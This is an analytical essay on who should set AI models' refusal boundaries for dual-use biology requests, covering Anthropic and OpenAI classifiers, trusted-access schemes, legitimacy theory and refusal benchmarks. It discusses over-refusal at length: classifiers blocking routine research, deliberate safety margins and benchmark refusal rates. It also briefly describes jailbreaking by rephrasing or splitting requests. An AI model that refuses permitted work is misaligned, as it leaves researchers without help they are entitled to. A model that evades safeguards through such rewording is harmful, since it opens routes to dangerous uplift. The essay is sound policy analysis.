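# Involving scientific professional communities in setting AI refusal boundaries

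## How AI models refuse biology requests and who decides

An AI model's refusal boundary separates the requests it answers from those it declines or passes to a weaker model. Companies that build general-purpose models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), set these boundaries for a handful of subjects. Boundaries are especially hard to set in biology and computer security because many requests in those fields are dual-use, meaning an answer could serve legitimate research or help someone cause harm.

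AI companies currently decide for themselves which biology requests their models refuse. Virologists, synthetic biologists (who design and rebuild organisms), biosecurity specialists and computer security researchers have had to settle similar questions about which findings to publish and which to withhold, so they might seem natural partners in setting the boundary. Whether they could legitimately do so depends on what there is to decide, which in turn depends on how refusal boundaries are set in practice.

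### Dual use and the two possible errors

Dual use is much older than AI and is common in ordinary medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A person who asks a model how to grow a virus, or which part of a venom acts on blood pressure, could be working on a treatment or a weapon, and the wording of the request may be the same in both cases. Anthropic points out that capable attackers know this and can disguise a dangerous task as routine research.

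Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, and under-refusal means answering one that the model should have declined. Over-refusal is easier for the company to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone with harmful aims, and that a filter stops that request but also stops 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The filter will then stop about a thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one. The users who sent the harmless requests will notice, and some will complain, but a dangerous request that gets through may go undetected until someone has caused harm.

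How much an under-refusal matters depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what other sources give. A model that repeats a textbook gives hardly any, but a more capable model can give more, so the refusal boundary has to change as models improve. Anthropic described such a change in its June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The company had long blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work.

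Its evidence for the second point came from gene therapy, which uses adeno-associated viruses to carry therapeutic genes into cells. Anthropic had its models predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic reads the result as promising for therapy and as a warning about the design of dangerous viruses. The warning is indirect, since Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Still, it is hard to restrict this kind of skill without also restricting gene therapy research.

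### From a written policy to a blocked request

An AI company first sets out the purposes it forbids in a usage policy for customers. In *Voluntary commitments*, Anthropic undertakes to keep revising its policy and its detection methods in light of how people use its models. Developers then train the model to decline forbidden requests by giving it example requests with the replies they want and reinforcing replies of that kind. The trained model turns down many forbidden requests on its own, but users can sometimes get an answer it would otherwise withhold by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces, a technique known as a jailbreak.

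Companies therefore place a second system around the model. This classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a restricted category. Like the main model, it learns from examples, and somebody has to decide which examples count as restricted. Anthropic sets this out in a classifier constitution, a set of written rules stating what is allowed and what is restricted. Staff write or amend the rules, generate training data that follow them, retrain the classifier on those data, and then check how it behaves. A changed sentence in the constitution has no effect until the later steps are complete, but it can then change how the classifier treats a whole class of requests for every user at once.

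Anthropic describes biology requests as a spectrum with four bands: clearly harmless, very probably harmless, dual-use, and clearly harmful. Its classifier blocks the last two. It also blocks some of the very probably harmless requests as a safety margin, because the classifier makes mistakes and the company would rather it block a harmless request than allow a dangerous one. Some over-refusal is therefore deliberate, and removing all of it would mean giving up the margin.

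The last component determines what the user gets in place of an answer. Older systems refused the request. With its Fable models, Anthropic uses a fallback: when the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the substitute is used because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk task. The switch may matter little to a student with a simple question, but it is close to a refusal for a specialist whose problem only the stronger model can solve.

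### Claude Fable 5 in June and August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of the safeguards lifted. Fable 5's safeguards in biology and chemistry were so broad that most requests fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and later to its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad. According to the launch announcement, its priority was to release the model safely and soon, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. Anthropic later said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the biology classifier improved. The decision gave other users earlier access to the model but restricted people with biology questions.

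Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but this figure understates their effect on biologists. It is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never asked about biology, and is compatible with a fallback on nearly every question a biologist asked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and cites complaints that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

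On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had corrected the classifier. Over several weeks its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to add detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the changes, made new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. In Anthropic's tests the number of biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent across its products. People could now get the full model's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework far more often, and health professionals could use it for more clinical tasks.

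If 1,000 biology requests fell back before the change, about 150 would do so after it, but the percentage does not show how many of those 150 are harmless. It also does not distinguish between two ways of reducing over-refusal. A company can tolerate more risk, or it can teach the classifier to tell similar requests apart, which can reduce under-refusal too. Anthropic says its classifier is better at recognizing subtle differences. On under-refusal, its announcement says only that the new version would "still generally trigger for harmful and dual-use research biology content". To judge the trade-off, an outside virologist would need the rate of missed dangerous requests before and after the change.

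The August rewrite helped patients, students and clinicians, but it did little for scientists whose work is closest to dangerous applications. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so Anthropic considered Fable 5 not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company pointed to trusted access as a separate route for these scientists.

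Newer models have kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again presents one underlying model in two versions, with strong biology safeguards on Fable 5.2. In test results from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a benchmark of agentic scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The restrictions therefore made little difference on average across those tasks, but they appear to matter much more for protein design. For the design of new protein binders, Anthropic lists a score of 85.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

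### Trusted access

Trusted access gives vetted people or institutions a model with looser restrictions. A classifier that sorts requests by their content can't distinguish a vaccine laboratory from an attacker if both send the same words. Trusted access can avoid this problem by vetting who sends the requests, provided that somebody can tell the two apart by other means.

In June, Anthropic first planned to give a small number of researchers from life science organisations access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the computer security safeguards still in place. That plan has since become the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives people who work in the life sciences access to the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes the program's biology safeguards as looser than the usual ones, which suggests that they still block some requests,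 whereas the June plan would have removed them. The program includes Opus and Sonnet, the company's less powerful model families, which also suggests that a request that falls back to another model may still face restrictions.

By November Anthropic was calling the programme "recently expanded". Organisations pursuing beneficial applications in biomedical research can apply, and Anthropic vets them. To use the Mythos models, users must by default let the company keep the data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse.

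OpenAI runs several access schemes. Its most specialised biology models are called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI released the first version to qualified customers in the United States in April 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*) and extended access to eligible organisations worldwide in June (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, access now has two tiers. Discovery covers everyday scientific work such as literature review, data analysis and experiment planning, under its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has opened to a limited set of organisations. Access to Research requires a further review, even for those already approved for Discovery. Laboratories at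 US universities have a separate route, through which the principal investigator or a designated lab lead applies.

OpenAI's *Request access* requires organisations applying for the GPT-Rosalind preview to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. They must also have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a designated person accountable for safety, and give access only to individuals with a defined and approved need. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check.

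OpenAI has a further scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, for scientists who want its general models rather than Rosalind. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved purposes can be broad and include vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health work and supervised teaching. In return, the institution must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours and indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from use that breaches the terms.

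Approved scientists still face a second refusal boundary, which OpenAI also sets. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a related scheme for select institutions, the models may give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block output associated with weaponisation or other acute risks.

The terms of Trusted Access for Biology Research do not specify how long access lasts. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time during access, change the terms by posting an update, and suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" without a refund. This makes access unreliable for research projects that run over several years, although a company needs some power to act immediately when it discovers misuse.

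The criteria also favour large organisations. A large pharmaceutical firm already has compliance staff and controls against insider risk. A small laboratory may have to create them, and an unaffiliated researcher has no institution to make the required promises. The criteria are reasonable proxies for trustworthiness, but they measure how an organisation governs itself. They are a much weaker guide to whether a particular experiment is dangerous, which a fellow virologist would be best placed to judge.

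### Five decisions inside one boundary

Setting a refusal boundary involves at least five separate decisions: what the rule says, how cautiously to apply it, how to test it, who is exempt, and how to handle complaints. A scientific community could take part in one of these and have no say in the rest. Both companies now make all five decisions themselves, and outside experts contribute when the companies invite them.

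Anthropic writes the classifier's constitution, and requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design fall back because the company says it considers those areas dual-use. External experts commented on the August rewrite, which is the clearest case of specialist involvement in the arrangement. But Anthropic chose the experts and named none of them in the announcement. It also did not report what they advised or which suggestions it rejected, so readers can learn very little about their influence.

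Companies that agree on which requests are dangerous can still differ on how cautious to be. One may set a narrower safety margin because it is more concerned about over-refusal. In June Anthropic accepted a very wide margin so that it could release the model early, and in August it narrowed the margin. In its announcement, Anthropic describes feedback on the rule changes but does not mention any outside role in choosing the margin's width or in the original decision to launch with nearly all of biology blocked.

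Outsiders have contributed most through testing. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that broadly defeats the safeguards. External testing organisations had not found one on long agentic tasks either, though the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial trial. Anthropic reports these results under computer security, so they are at most indirect evidence about the biology classifier. They also show only whether a determined person can bypass the safeguards. Checking whether the safeguards refuse the right requests requires tests on harmless and harmful questions like those in refusal benchmarks.

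The companies share some power over exemptions with government, and with nobody else. Anthropic planned the expansion of Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government. The model later became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after export controls had ended and the government had given its approval. An outside body can therefore overrule a company on who may use a model. Within those limits, the company decides who gets access. OpenAI reviews each application for GPT-Rosalind. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further initiative in which OpenAI also chooses which developers of biodefence tools will receive sponsored access. Neither company's scheme reserves a role for a scientific society or peer panel in judging applicants.

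Complaints also go back to the company that set the boundary, and it decides whether they have merit. Applicants with questions about a GPT-Rosalind decision follow the instructions in the decision notice and write to OpenAI support if the next step is still unclear. They can apply again, but approval is not guaranteed. Anthropic has better-developed channels for reporting ways around its safeguards than for reporting harmless requests caught by mistake. Its bug bounties, run through the platform HackerOne, cover vulnerabilities in its classifiers and give outsiders a defined procedure for reporting them. Users whose harmless requests fall back have a general invitation to send feedback, and the company can also look for false positives in the data it retains.

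## What would make a scientific community's role legitimate

A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with it. When an AI company sends a virologist's harmless question to a weaker model, the virologist can complain only to the company that set the boundary. If the company let a society of virologists decide instead, and the society kept the same boundary, the virologist would get no more help than before but might have a better reason to accept the result.

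### Where legitimacy comes from

Much of the relevant theory grew out of arguments about the European Union, which makes binding rules for people who have little direct say in them. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, starts from the idea that people who believe a government is legitimate feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily escape punishment. Refusal boundaries rely on some of the same willingness to comply, because a refused researcher can often reword the question or take it to a model with fewer safeguards, and has little reason to hold back if the boundary seems arbitrary.

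Scharpf adds that the need for justification grows with the interests at stake. By that measure, a company needs only a modest justification for blocking a coursework question, but a much stronger one for blocking vaccine research or leaving open a route to a dangerous pathogen.

Scharpf names two sources of legitimacy. A policy has input legitimacy when the people who live under it had a say in it, directly or through representatives they can remove. It has output legitimacy when it solves a problem that those people share. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process between input and output. Her later essay, *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), lists five criteria for it: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. For a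 refusal boundary, input legitimacy depends on whether researchers, patients and the wider public had a voice. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether the people setting the boundary worked competently, fairly and in the open. Output legitimacy depends on whether the boundary stops dangerous requests and lets harmless ones through.

Strength in one source of legitimacy does not always make up for weakness in another. In Schmidt's account, good results can offset thin participation, and wide participation can legitimate a policy that works badly, but even an excellent process cannot compensate for bad results or minimal participation. A bad process, however, damages the legitimacy gained from results and participation. When the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, the scandal overshadowed its achievements. Scharpf doubts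 that strength in any one source can fully replace another. On either view, a company could not make its refusal boundary legitimate just by running an orderly, well-documented panel.

Schmidt considers process indispensable where citizens are far removed from the decision and where results stay uncertain for some time. Both conditions hold for refusal boundaries, since a model's users don't elect the people who set them and under-refusals are hard to detect. The criteria can also conflict. A company that published its classifier's rules in full would be more transparent, but it would also help attackers find the classifier's weaknesses.

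### Communities and hired experts

Anthropic consulted outside experts when it rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August 2026, which raises the question of what a scientific community would add. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) argues that no scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each understands neighbouring fields well enough to criticise work in them, and these overlaps link all of science into a network. Its members train newcomers, referee papers and choose who fills university posts. Polanyi describes their authority as "established between scientists, not above them".

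A professional community is a group whose members share training and standards, control who joins, and hold one another to those standards. Experts hired by the company may know just as much, but the company picks them, chooses their questions and can stop consulting them, and each speaks only as an individual. A community can choose and replace its own representatives, and it can keep objecting when the company no longer wants its advice.

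A scientific community would find it hard to speak as one body. Polanyi thought of scientific opinion as split into thousands of fragments, with no single person holding all of it. A virology society would have to turn those fragments into one position by vote or committee, and virologists who lost the vote or never joined the society could fairly say that it did not speak for them.

The four communities most often concerned with dual-use requests also know different things and have different stakes. Virologists know how viruses infect, spread and change, and which laboratory steps are difficult. Over-refusal in virology hurts them most, and their careers may give them reason to favour a looser line. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports private worries among virologists that journals favour work with real biological material over safer simulations,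 and that the pressure to publish encourages risk-taking. Biosecurity specialists study how accidents and attacks happen and how to prevent them. Over-refusal hurts them less, and their field probably gains money and attention when people take the danger seriously, so they may have an interest in a stricter line. But profession doesn't reliably predict opinion. The critics of gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties, included microbiologists as well as biosecurity experts.

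Synthetic biologists know how to get a designed genetic sequence to work in a cell, so they can judge how far a design is from a living organism. Their field is close to industry, where restrictions can be expensive. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, mention predictions that more than a billion dollars in royalties would depend on a patent fight over one gene-editing technique. Computer security researchers know how attackers combine small flaws and how filters fail, which would help in testing any classifier, including one for biology. Their own work often requires attack code, so a strict boundary in computer security could slow their work and reduce their income. Security researchers and virologists have no special knowledge of each other's fields, so most members of a single panel of "scientists" would be voting outside their competence on any given request.

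### From comment to veto

"Involving" a community can mean giving it very different amounts of power. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks the ways residents could take part in American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes on eight rungs, each giving them more power over the outcome than the one below. A virology society, for example, could be involved in setting AI refusal boundaries at any of these levels.

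| Rung, from the bottom | What the virology society would do |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Lend its name to an advisory board that the company uses for publicity |
| Therapy | Send members to courses on wording requests "properly", as if the researchers were the problem |
| Informing | Receive notice of new rules, with no channel for a reply |
| Consultation | Comment on draft rules, which the company may then leave unchanged |
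| Placation | Hold a few seats on a board and draft rules or tests, while the company judges whether to use them |
| Partnership | Write rules and tests jointly with the company, under terms neither can change alone |
| Delegated power | Hold most of the seats on the body that sets virology rules, or a veto over changes to them |
| Citizen control | Govern the virology boundary itself, with the company carrying out its decisions |

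Arnstein calls informing, consultation and placation tokenism when participants are offered nothing more, because they can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act. By that standard, the experts who commented on Anthropic's August rewrite had at most a consultative role. The kind of work a scientific society does is a poor guide to how much power it has. Virologists who spend a year writing a test set that the company may discard have less power than virologists who can block a release after meeting for an afternoon.

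A working partnership also takes money and independence. In Philadelphia, residents rewrote the participation section of the city's application for federal funds and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee. They also won more than $20,000 a month for their own organisers and technical staff, and the right to delay any plan until the city had negotiated with them over their objections. Arnstein counted only about fifteen such arrangements among the first seventy-five cities in the programme, and in all but one, the city shared power because angry residents demanded it. A virology society with no budget and no access to test results would find it hard to bargain, even with a formal seat.

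Arnstein's ladder ranks forms of participation by how much power they give participants. Arnstein was writing about poor residents whose neighbourhoods other people were planning, and giving them more power was usually fairer. Virologists also live with a boundary that other people set, but some of their research creates the risk the boundary is meant to reduce, and strangers would suffer if that research went wrong. Giving virologists more power over the boundary could therefore make it less legitimate in the eyes of everyone else.

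### The argument in five premises

The case for giving a scientific community a real share in the decision rests on five premises:

1. Drawing the line needs specialist knowledge.
2. Specialists can agree on where the line should go.
3. They would judge without undue self-interest.
4. They would answer to the people their decisions affect.
5. Their judgment would change what models do.

If all five conditions hold, a community could improve the boundary and give refused researchers and the public good reason to accept it. If the task didn't require specialist knowledge, there would be no reason to single out virologists, because a panel of judges or randomly chosen citizens would do as well. Agreement matters because a company facing two equally qualified camps could adopt whichever view suited it and present the result as the community's. The agreement need not be complete, since virologists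 who disagreed about hard cases could still settle the easy ones or tell the company how divided opinion was.

Specialists' self-interest affects whether anyone should trust their knowledge. Every specialist has some stake in the outcome, so a rule against all interests would exclude everyone who understands the subject. The requirement is only that these interests do not decide the result. Accountability to the people affected is a separate requirement, because a disinterested panel can still make mistakes. A researcher refused in error, or a town exposed to an avoidable risk, needs someone who must explain the decision and can face consequences for it.

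A scientific community's advice has no effect until the AI company retrains its classifier to follow it. Even then, the advice may achieve little if a user can get the same dangerous answer from another company's model.

The more power the society has on Arnstein's ladder, the more firmly each of the five premises must hold. If the society only comments on a draft, it is nearly enough that virologists know something useful and that the company listens. Disagreement among the virologists may even be informative, and the company can discount a self-interested comment. If the society has a veto or makes a binding decision, all five premises matter much more, because nobody else can correct its errors. Evidence strong enough to rule out a veto may therefore not weaken the case for consultation.

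### Should scientists govern themselves?

Polanyi thought that scientists should govern science. He compared research to a jigsaw puzzle, which helpers finish fastest when they work in sight of one another and each responds to the piece somebody else has just fitted. Under a single director, they would work only as fast as one mind could. Scientists coordinate in the same way by responding to published results. Since nobody can predict where those results will lead, Polanyi thought that an outside authority could "kill or mutilate" the advance of science but could not shape it. An AI company that sends most virology questions to a weaker model looks rather like that outside authority.

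Polanyi's argument nevertheless gives a virology society less support than it seems to. He wanted scientists to choose their own problems and judge one another's work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, and none of these criteria measures danger. He expressly excluded research in industrial and government laboratories from his argument. His best example of unpredictability also counts against scientists as judges of risk. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, a BBC programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell for technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one.

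Polanyi also distrusted central committees even when scientists ran them. After the war the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, drew up lists of neglected subjects for universities to support. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list, found the result vague and trivial, and judged that the exercise had almost no effect. A committee deciding which questions all other virologists may ask a model would be much the same kind of central authority. *Science in a Democratic Republic* (2022) objects more broadly that Polanyi underplayed how much science depends on the wider society and how much science can disrupt that society.

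### Should the public decide?

The people who would bear the harm also have a claim to a say in the boundary. The New Atlantis recounts a 2015 argument in which Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson compared gain-of-function experiments with medical trials. Volunteers in a trial have consented to the danger, but an escaped pathogen could infect people who never knew about the experiment. A model that helped someone build such a pathogen would expose the same people, and they have not consented to the AI company's refusal boundary either.

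The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2007), in *Scientific Research–Who Should Govern?*, rejects both scientific autonomy and market forces as ways of setting the research agenda. He looks instead for a form of democracy that avoids a "tyranny of ignorance", in which uninformed majorities decide. *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (Kitcher, 2013) describes his ideal, which he calls well-ordered science, as a hypothetical discussion among representatives of every point of view. They first learn enough to correct identifiable factual errors, then look for a research plan that advances everyone's projects as far as possible without slighting anybody's interests. Kitcher accepts that some questions should have no public answer, such as how to build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon from ingredients anyone can buy.

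This ideal applies to refusal boundaries only by analogy. Kitcher developed it mainly for deciding which research to support, and *Science's Social Responsibility*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of one of his earlier books, notes that he says little about moral constraints on inquiry. Not everyone accepts the ideal even as a standard for research. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, disputes Kitcher's arguments for measuring science against an ideal democratic discussion.

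Turning a hypothetical discussion into a real institution is also a problem. Kitcher suggests citizen juries that would learn about the science, report back to the public and perhaps arbitrate some difficult questions. In *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, Richardson replies that Kitcher seems unwilling to trust actual citizens to decide public ends, and that democratic bodies need the power to settle important matters. Richardson's proposal would put the jury several rungs higher on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

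Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut are more suspicious of the tutoring itself. In their account, when scientists regulate themselves, they narrow the discussion to the risks they know best and then treat public dissent as a failure to understand the science. People who object to a technology often understand it well enough but have different ideas about how to live with it. They disagree with Kitcher here because a briefing from virologists could correct a jury's mistakes but also teach it which worries count. They want a wider range of people present when the question is first framed, and repeated chances to reopen it.

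The public's claim to decide is strongest on how much risk to tolerate and how much research to give up to reduce it. It is weaker on whether a particular laboratory method would help an attacker, which most people cannot judge. Discussing such details publicly would also create an information hazard, because a list of the most dangerous virology questions would help attackers. A workable arrangement might let a public body set the tolerance for risk and have specialists apply it to requests, although the two tasks will sometimes overlap.

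### Should the company decide?

The company can reply that whoever is responsible for a product must control it. If a model helps someone make a weapon, regulators, courts and journalists will turn to the developer, and probably not to a scientific society that advised it. The company also sees how people use the model and can respond to a new jailbreak at once. Scharpf observed that governments find it harder to act effectively when more parties hold a veto, and the same applies here. If a society could veto tighter rules, a known gap could stay open while its members conferred. A veto over looser rules would be safer, since at worst it would prolong over-refusal, but it would be of little use to researchers who want the boundary relaxed.

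The company's responsibility for its model is a good reason to let it act alone in an emergency. It is a weaker reason to let the company write every rule, because manufacturers commonly remain responsible for products that must meet standards set by others. The company also answers to its customers and investors, but not to everyone its refusals affect. A patient whose treatment arrives late because a classifier blocked the research has no contract with the company and may never learn the cause.

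Scharpf describes how legislatures delegate decisions without giving them up altogether. They let independent central banks and regulators make policy, but the law specifies the goals and means, and the legislature can overturn their choices or end their independence. A company could let a scientific society set its virology rules on similar terms, keeping the power to override them and publishing its reasons whenever it did so. Unlike a central bank, though, the society would get its authority from a company that the public never chose, rather than from a legislature that voters can remove.

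## What specialists can and cannot settle about a refusal line

The first two of the five premises are that drawing the line needs specialist knowledge and that specialists can agree on where it should go. Breaking the decision into parts makes both easier to test, because virologists know a lot about some parts but no more than anyone else about others.

### A simple rule for refusing

Suppose an AI company has to decide whether its model should answer one kind of biology question, and has to treat all askers alike. A simple rule weighs the expected harm of answering against the expected benefit. The company should refuse when

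p × u × H > (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of askers who would misuse the answer, and u is the uplift, or the added chance that each misuser causes a catastrophe because the model answered. H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and b is the benefit to each honest asker. H and b need a common unit, and the examples below use lives. The numbers in the examples are invented, with H fixed at a million lives and b at 0.00001 lives.

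| Invented case | p | u | Expected deaths per million askers | Lives saved per million askers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone, higher uplift | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 10 | Refuse |
| Open to everyone, lower uplift | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 10 | Answer |
| Vetted users, higher uplift | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 10 | Answer |

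In the first case, one asker in a million wants to do harm, and the answer gives that person an extra one in ten thousand chance (u) of killing a million people. For every million askers, that means 100 expected deaths. Answering the honest askers saves one life per 100,000 answers, or about ten lives, so the company should refuse. If u is really one in a million, the expected deaths fall to one and the company should answer. It should also answer at the original u if it has vetted its users so well that only one in a hundred million would misuse the answer. This is the reasoning behind trusted access.

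The result depends on very small numbers. With the other figures from the first case, the break-even value of u is one in 100,000. Specialists who put u at one in 10,000 and one in a million would both call the chance tiny, yet their estimates fall on opposite sides of that value. The case for vetting is also fragile, because it assumes that u stays the same. A vetted scientist who wanted to do harm would already have training and a laboratory, and if that made u a hundred times larger, vetting would gain nothing.

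The rule also leaves out harms short of a catastrophe, and it treats each kind of request separately, although an attacker can combine the answers to several innocent-looking ones. It also assumes that refusing removes the uplift. If another company's model would give the same answer, u is close to zero however dangerous the information is. The benefit b shrinks as well, since honest askers can also go elsewhere.

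### Which terms specialists can estimate

Virologists are best placed to estimate part of u. They can say which step of a laboratory procedure an answer helps with, whether textbooks already cover it, and how often trained people fail at it. They know less about how an attacker would use the help, a question closer to the work of biosecurity specialists.

Estimating p, the share of askers with harmful aims, is mostly intelligence work. It depends on how many people want to start an epidemic and how many of them would ask this model this question. An intelligence agency may be tracking some of them, and the company can look for suspicious accounts in its own usage data. A virology society has access to neither the agency's information nor the company's data, and its members' laboratory experience cannot replace them.

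H is partly a scientific question, since specialists in infectious disease can estimate how far a pathogen would spread and how many people it would kill. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, use this kind of knowledge to decide which AI capabilities matter most. They focus mainly on models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, but their reasoning also applies to general-purpose models. They want evaluators to look first for capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent able to cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable event in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread from person to person are a lower priority because, although they can kill many people, the damage is self-limiting.

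Pannu and colleagues also want evaluators to judge what a model can do rather than whether a request mentions a pathogen on an official list. Modern biotechnology can move traits from one organism to another, so a list may miss a new danger and give its users false confidence. They accept that lists make rules clear and easy to follow, which matters for a classifier that has to sort millions of requests.

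Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that their order of priorities includes a value judgment. They put rare disasters first because these would be so large, while traditional biosafety practice pays more attention to less serious but more common accidents. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement because it is about how much weight rare disasters deserve.

Working researchers know most about the benefit of an answer. They can say how many hours it saves and whether a weaker model would have done as well. But estimating how many lives those hours save takes a long chain of guesses, and some of the value of research, such as teaching or plain understanding, can't be measured in lives. Somebody also has to decide whether a death that a model helped to cause counts for more than a death that a delayed treatment failed to prevent. A virologist has no more authority on questions like these than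 a patient or a taxpayer.

Researchers have tried to estimate the whole harm side of the rule. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if models reached certain capabilities. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that rise amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year. This is a reason for concern, but the estimate combines p, u and the number of askers in a single figure, so a company can't use it to decide which questions to refuse.

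GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for using capability tests to estimate expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six specialists and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave their own low, middle and high estimates alongside the author's. The executive summary calls for better evidence and more expert discussion of the assumptions.

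### Three tests of where models draw the line

Specialists have also written sample requests and decided how a model should respond to each. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a specialist panel drawing the line itself. The team works at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and developed its risk categories with outside partners including the research institute RAND. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand. The 249 most dangerous prompts cover narrow topics such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, and a model should refuse them for practically everyone. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer them only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, although some touch on risky subjects in general terms, and a model should answer them for any user. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review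 and needed consensus approval.

The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Models refused between 5.6 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous and dual-use prompts. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, and those it refused were mostly close to the boundary. A panel's verdict on a model can be out of date within weeks. When the team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the dangerous and dual-use prompts than in its first run, and GPT-5.5 refused 15 points fewer.

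*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using files and software tools. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file that the agent must analyse to notice the danger. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on those with concealed hazards.

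Most combinations refused routine work more often than concealed hazards. The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across combinations, which Wintermute and colleagues take as a sign that refusals depend on the wording of a request and not on the biology behind it. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks and the model itself declined 4 per cent. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped make the test, on using leading models for his work in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

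These results support the premise that setting a refusal line requires specialist knowledge. The specialists could hide dangers that filters and models usually missed, and they could recognise ordinary research described in alarming terms. Even when the team told the models to judge whether each task was dangerous, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused fewer than 20 per cent of the concealed hazards. However, the filters blocked so many requests that the team could count few of the models' own judgments, and newer models may do better.

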